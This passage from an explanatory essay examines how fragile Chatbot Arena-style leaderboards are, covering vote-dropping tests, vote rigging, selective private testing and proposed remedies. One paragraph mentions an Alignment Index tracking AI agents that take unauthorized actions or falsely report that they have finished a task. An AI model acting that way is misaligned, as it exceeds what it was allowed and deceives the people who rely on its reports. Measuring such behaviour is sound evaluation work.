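where the rows of $X$ are the vectors $x_n$, and $V$ is a diagonal matrix of the values $p_n(1-p_n)$. The most influential votes are therefore upsets, in which the outcome differs most from the prediction. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of $p_n(1-p_n)$, which looks like a slip, since it would favor votes between more evenly matched models and the votes that the search found were upsets.)

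Any flip the test finds is real, even if the approximation is inaccurate, because the last step refits the model exactly. But a ranking that passes the test may still be fragile. The method adds up the effects of removing votes one at a time, so it can overlook a group of votes that matter only when they are removed together, a problem known as masking.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In a public set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. The votes date from when two versions of GPT-4 held the top places, so they aren't evidence of how models rank today.

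Both dropped votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. (The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 model originally ranked first, but removing a model's losses can only raise its ranking, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second.) One user had asked how to make Python classes that others can install, and preferred an answer that stopped partway through. The other had asked for challenging C++ projects and preferred a list of general AI projects. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times.

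The two votes don't show that bad data corrupted the ranking, because the search was for upsets that hurt one particular model and was bound to find some that looked odd. The other GPT-4 probably had some too, so deleting them on only one side would bias the result.

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other datasets. The last column of the table gives the number of dropped votes that changed which models shared first place under a more cautious ranking. In that ranking, a model shares first place unless another model's confidence interval lies entirely above its own.

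| Dataset | Judge | Votes | Dropped to change the leader | Share | Dropped to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
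| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 or 96 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

(For one MT-bench entry, the paper lists both 40 votes and 4%, which would be 96.)

MT-bench was the only model ranking that withstood the loss of 1% of its votes. It has 80 carefully designed questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges may explain the result, but MT-bench also compares only six models. The average model is therefore in a third of all votes, compared with a thirtieth in an arena with 60 models. The same number of votes involving the leader is a much smaller share of all votes in the larger arena, so part of the difference comes from measuring the removed votes as a percentage of the total.

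Neither human nor model judges produced consistently more robust rankings. On Chatbot Arena, changing the top five took three human votes or nine model votes, while changing the top three took 29 human votes or 24 model votes. A single vote could change the top ten with either kind of judge. On MT-bench, the rankings from model judges were more fragile.

### Why more votes need not help

If model A wins 50.5% of the votes in a head-to-head comparison with model B, its lead is 1% of the votes. Removing slightly more than 1% of the votes, all of them wins for A, would therefore reverse their order.

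| Votes | A's win rate, with 95% margin | Votes to drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.5% ± 3.1 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 50.5% ± 0.3 | 1,001 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.5% ± 0.1 | 10,001 | 1.0% |

A's lead could easily be luck with 1,000 votes and is beyond doubt with a million, even though the same share of votes supports it in both cases. The confidence interval narrows with more votes because random errors cancel. Dropping the worst 1% of votes involves no cancellation, since each removal shifts the result in the same direction. Each removal has an influence proportional to $1/N$, but there are $N/100$ of them, so their combined effect does not depend on $N$.

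If the two models are exactly equal, the share even falls as votes accumulate. After $N$ votes, chance alone typically gives one of them a lead of $\sqrt N$ votes, which is 1% of 10,000 votes but 0.1% of a million.

Huang and colleagues also deleted 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. The leader of Chatbot Arena's human ranking stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials, and the leaders of all the other rankings stayed first every time. If bad votes are scattered at random, the confidence interval is a reasonable guide. The worst case found by the dropping test matters when bad votes favor one side, either because someone is cheating or because the voters differ from the people the ranking is meant to serve.

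### Near-ties and genuine leads

The two GPT-4 models were practically tied, which could explain the headline result. When two models are this close, a few votes will change the order under any method that must put one first, whether it uses means, medians or anything else.

The random deletions support this explanation. Removing 1% of the votes at random typically shifts a gap by about a tenth of its standard error. This changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, which implies that the original gap was only about 0.07 standard errors, so an ordinary confidence interval for the gap would already have included zero. The problem also occurs outside language models. Dropping 17 games from a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team.

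In reply, Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, and changing the leader then required deleting 38 votes. When they removed the second to fifth models, it required deleting 63, still only about 0.1% of the data. They also note that small deletions changed the rankings based on confidence intervals. On WebDev Arena, one model held first place alone by that stricter standard, and it lost its sole lead after 160 votes, or 1.5%, were deleted.

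The objection seems right about the two-vote result, which mostly shows that the leaderboard reported a difference it couldn't measure. It is less convincing about WebDev Arena, where the interval indicated a clear lead. Whether 1.5% is alarmingly small depends on how likely it is that 1.5% of votes are bad and all favor the same model.

### Manipulated votes and selected scores

Two studies examined deliberate manipulation. Users are supposed to vote without knowing which models they are comparing, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could often identify a model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, moving a model a few places near the top took a few hundred to a few thousand dishonest votes. Low-ranked models, which usually have fewer votes, were easier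 to move. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reported that hundreds of votes could be enough to move a model, partly because all the scores are fitted together, so a vote between two models can affect the rank of a third.

Both studies ran offline and did not affect the real leaderboard. The leaderboard's operator helped with the first study and said at the time that it knew of no attempts at manipulation. The operator already had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding logins and further checks.

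A company can also gain an advantage even when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. This best-of-N selection favors lucky scores. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of at least 6.3 points on the usual scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The highest score among 27 equally good versions would be too high by about two standard errors on average, or 13 points.

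Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. They found that 205 of 243 public models were no longer being offered for voting, although the official list of retired models had only 47. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. It also estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that this gain disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead corresponds to a 51.6% win rate. A gain of that size indicates little about a model's quality but can reorder closely matched leaders, so both sides' arguments have some force.

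Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, but this reply is weaker than it looks, because a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from such random variation.

### Arena in 2026

Arena still lets companies test several private versions of a model. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company receives the results, and if it releases the model, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This is a sensible remedy for companies picking a version that scored well by luck, particularly if the final score excludes the votes used to pick it. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and reweights votes so that frequent matchups don't distort the scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including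 a strict limit on private versions and publication of every score.

Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users in these chats favored the answer on the left and favored models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model. Dropping or down-weighting unusual votes could not have corrected these biases, because so many voters share them.

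Some of Arena's newer rankings don't rely on preference votes alone. In October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index, which tracks how often AI agents take unauthorized actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家. Such rankings depend on how Arena defines each failure. Four days after the launch, it changed how its separate agent leaderboard scores command-line errors, and many models changed rank.

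### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Filtering suspicious voters.** The first manipulation study tested a filter that compares each user's votes with those of typical users. It caught simulated attackers who voted at random when their favored model wasn't involved, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly altered scores made this copying detectable, but alterations large enough to help also scrambled the ranking that honest visitors saw. At its 1% significance level, the filter would flag about 10,000 of every million honest voters, and those with unusual tastes would be the most likely to lose their vote. Logins and rate limits avoid that problem and make an attack more expensive, although someone with enough money could still hire real people to vote.

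Researchers have mostly tested robust Bradley-Terry fits on problems other than ranking AI models. *CURATRON* (2024) simulated comparisons among 500 items and corrupted a few entries in the table of log-odds by 5 to 10 units each. A shift of 5 turns an even match into a 99.3% favorite. A robust method can look for corruption that large because it contradicts the rest of the table, but a handful of extra votes between near-equal models creates no such contradiction. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) assumes a mix of faithful and adversarial voters. An attacker who votes normally except when one particular model appears doesn't clearly belong to either group.

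Capping the influence of upsets, as R3M does for preference labels, would probably help little here. A cap set at the influence of a vote between two equally rated models would at most halve the influence of any vote, so closing a gap that now takes two votes might take four.

Counting wins is a simpler alternative. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) found it considerably more robust to several kinds of noise than a model-based method. But counting wins suits tournaments in which everyone meets the same opponents, and Arena doesn't work that way. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that a company can inflate its favorite model's average win rate by entering many slightly weaker models for it to beat. They knew of no earlier work that had put rankings of language models through a worst-case dropping test, so how these alternatives would perform on one is an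 open question.

MT-bench is the only evidence on the effect of expert raters, and it differs from the public arenas in its questions and number of models as well as its judges. Isolating the effect of expertise would require experts and the public to judge the same pairs of answers. Huang and colleagues also recommend asking voters how confident they are and removing prompts that don't separate good models from bad ones, but they tested neither idea.

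**Publishing tied groups** has the most direct support of these remedies. In four of the five crowdsourced or model-judged arenas above MT-bench in the table, changing the group in first place took between 4 and 15 times as many votes as changing the single leader. In Search Arena it took fewer votes, 25 instead of 61, because a small change in the votes may be enough to bring in a model just outside the group.

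Arena now shows both an exact rank and a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. It describes two models as tied if their spreads overlap, which is slightly too generous. Suppose three models have score intervals of 10 to 11, 8.5 to 10.5 and 8 to 9. The first could rank first or second and the third could rank second or third, so their spreads overlap at second place even though their score intervals don't overlap. For comparing two models, the score intervals are a better guide than the rank spreads, and an interval for the difference between the two scores is better still.

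None of these intervals shows how few votes would have to be dropped to overturn a lead. A leaderboard could easily publish that number next to each rank, since the dropping test took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.
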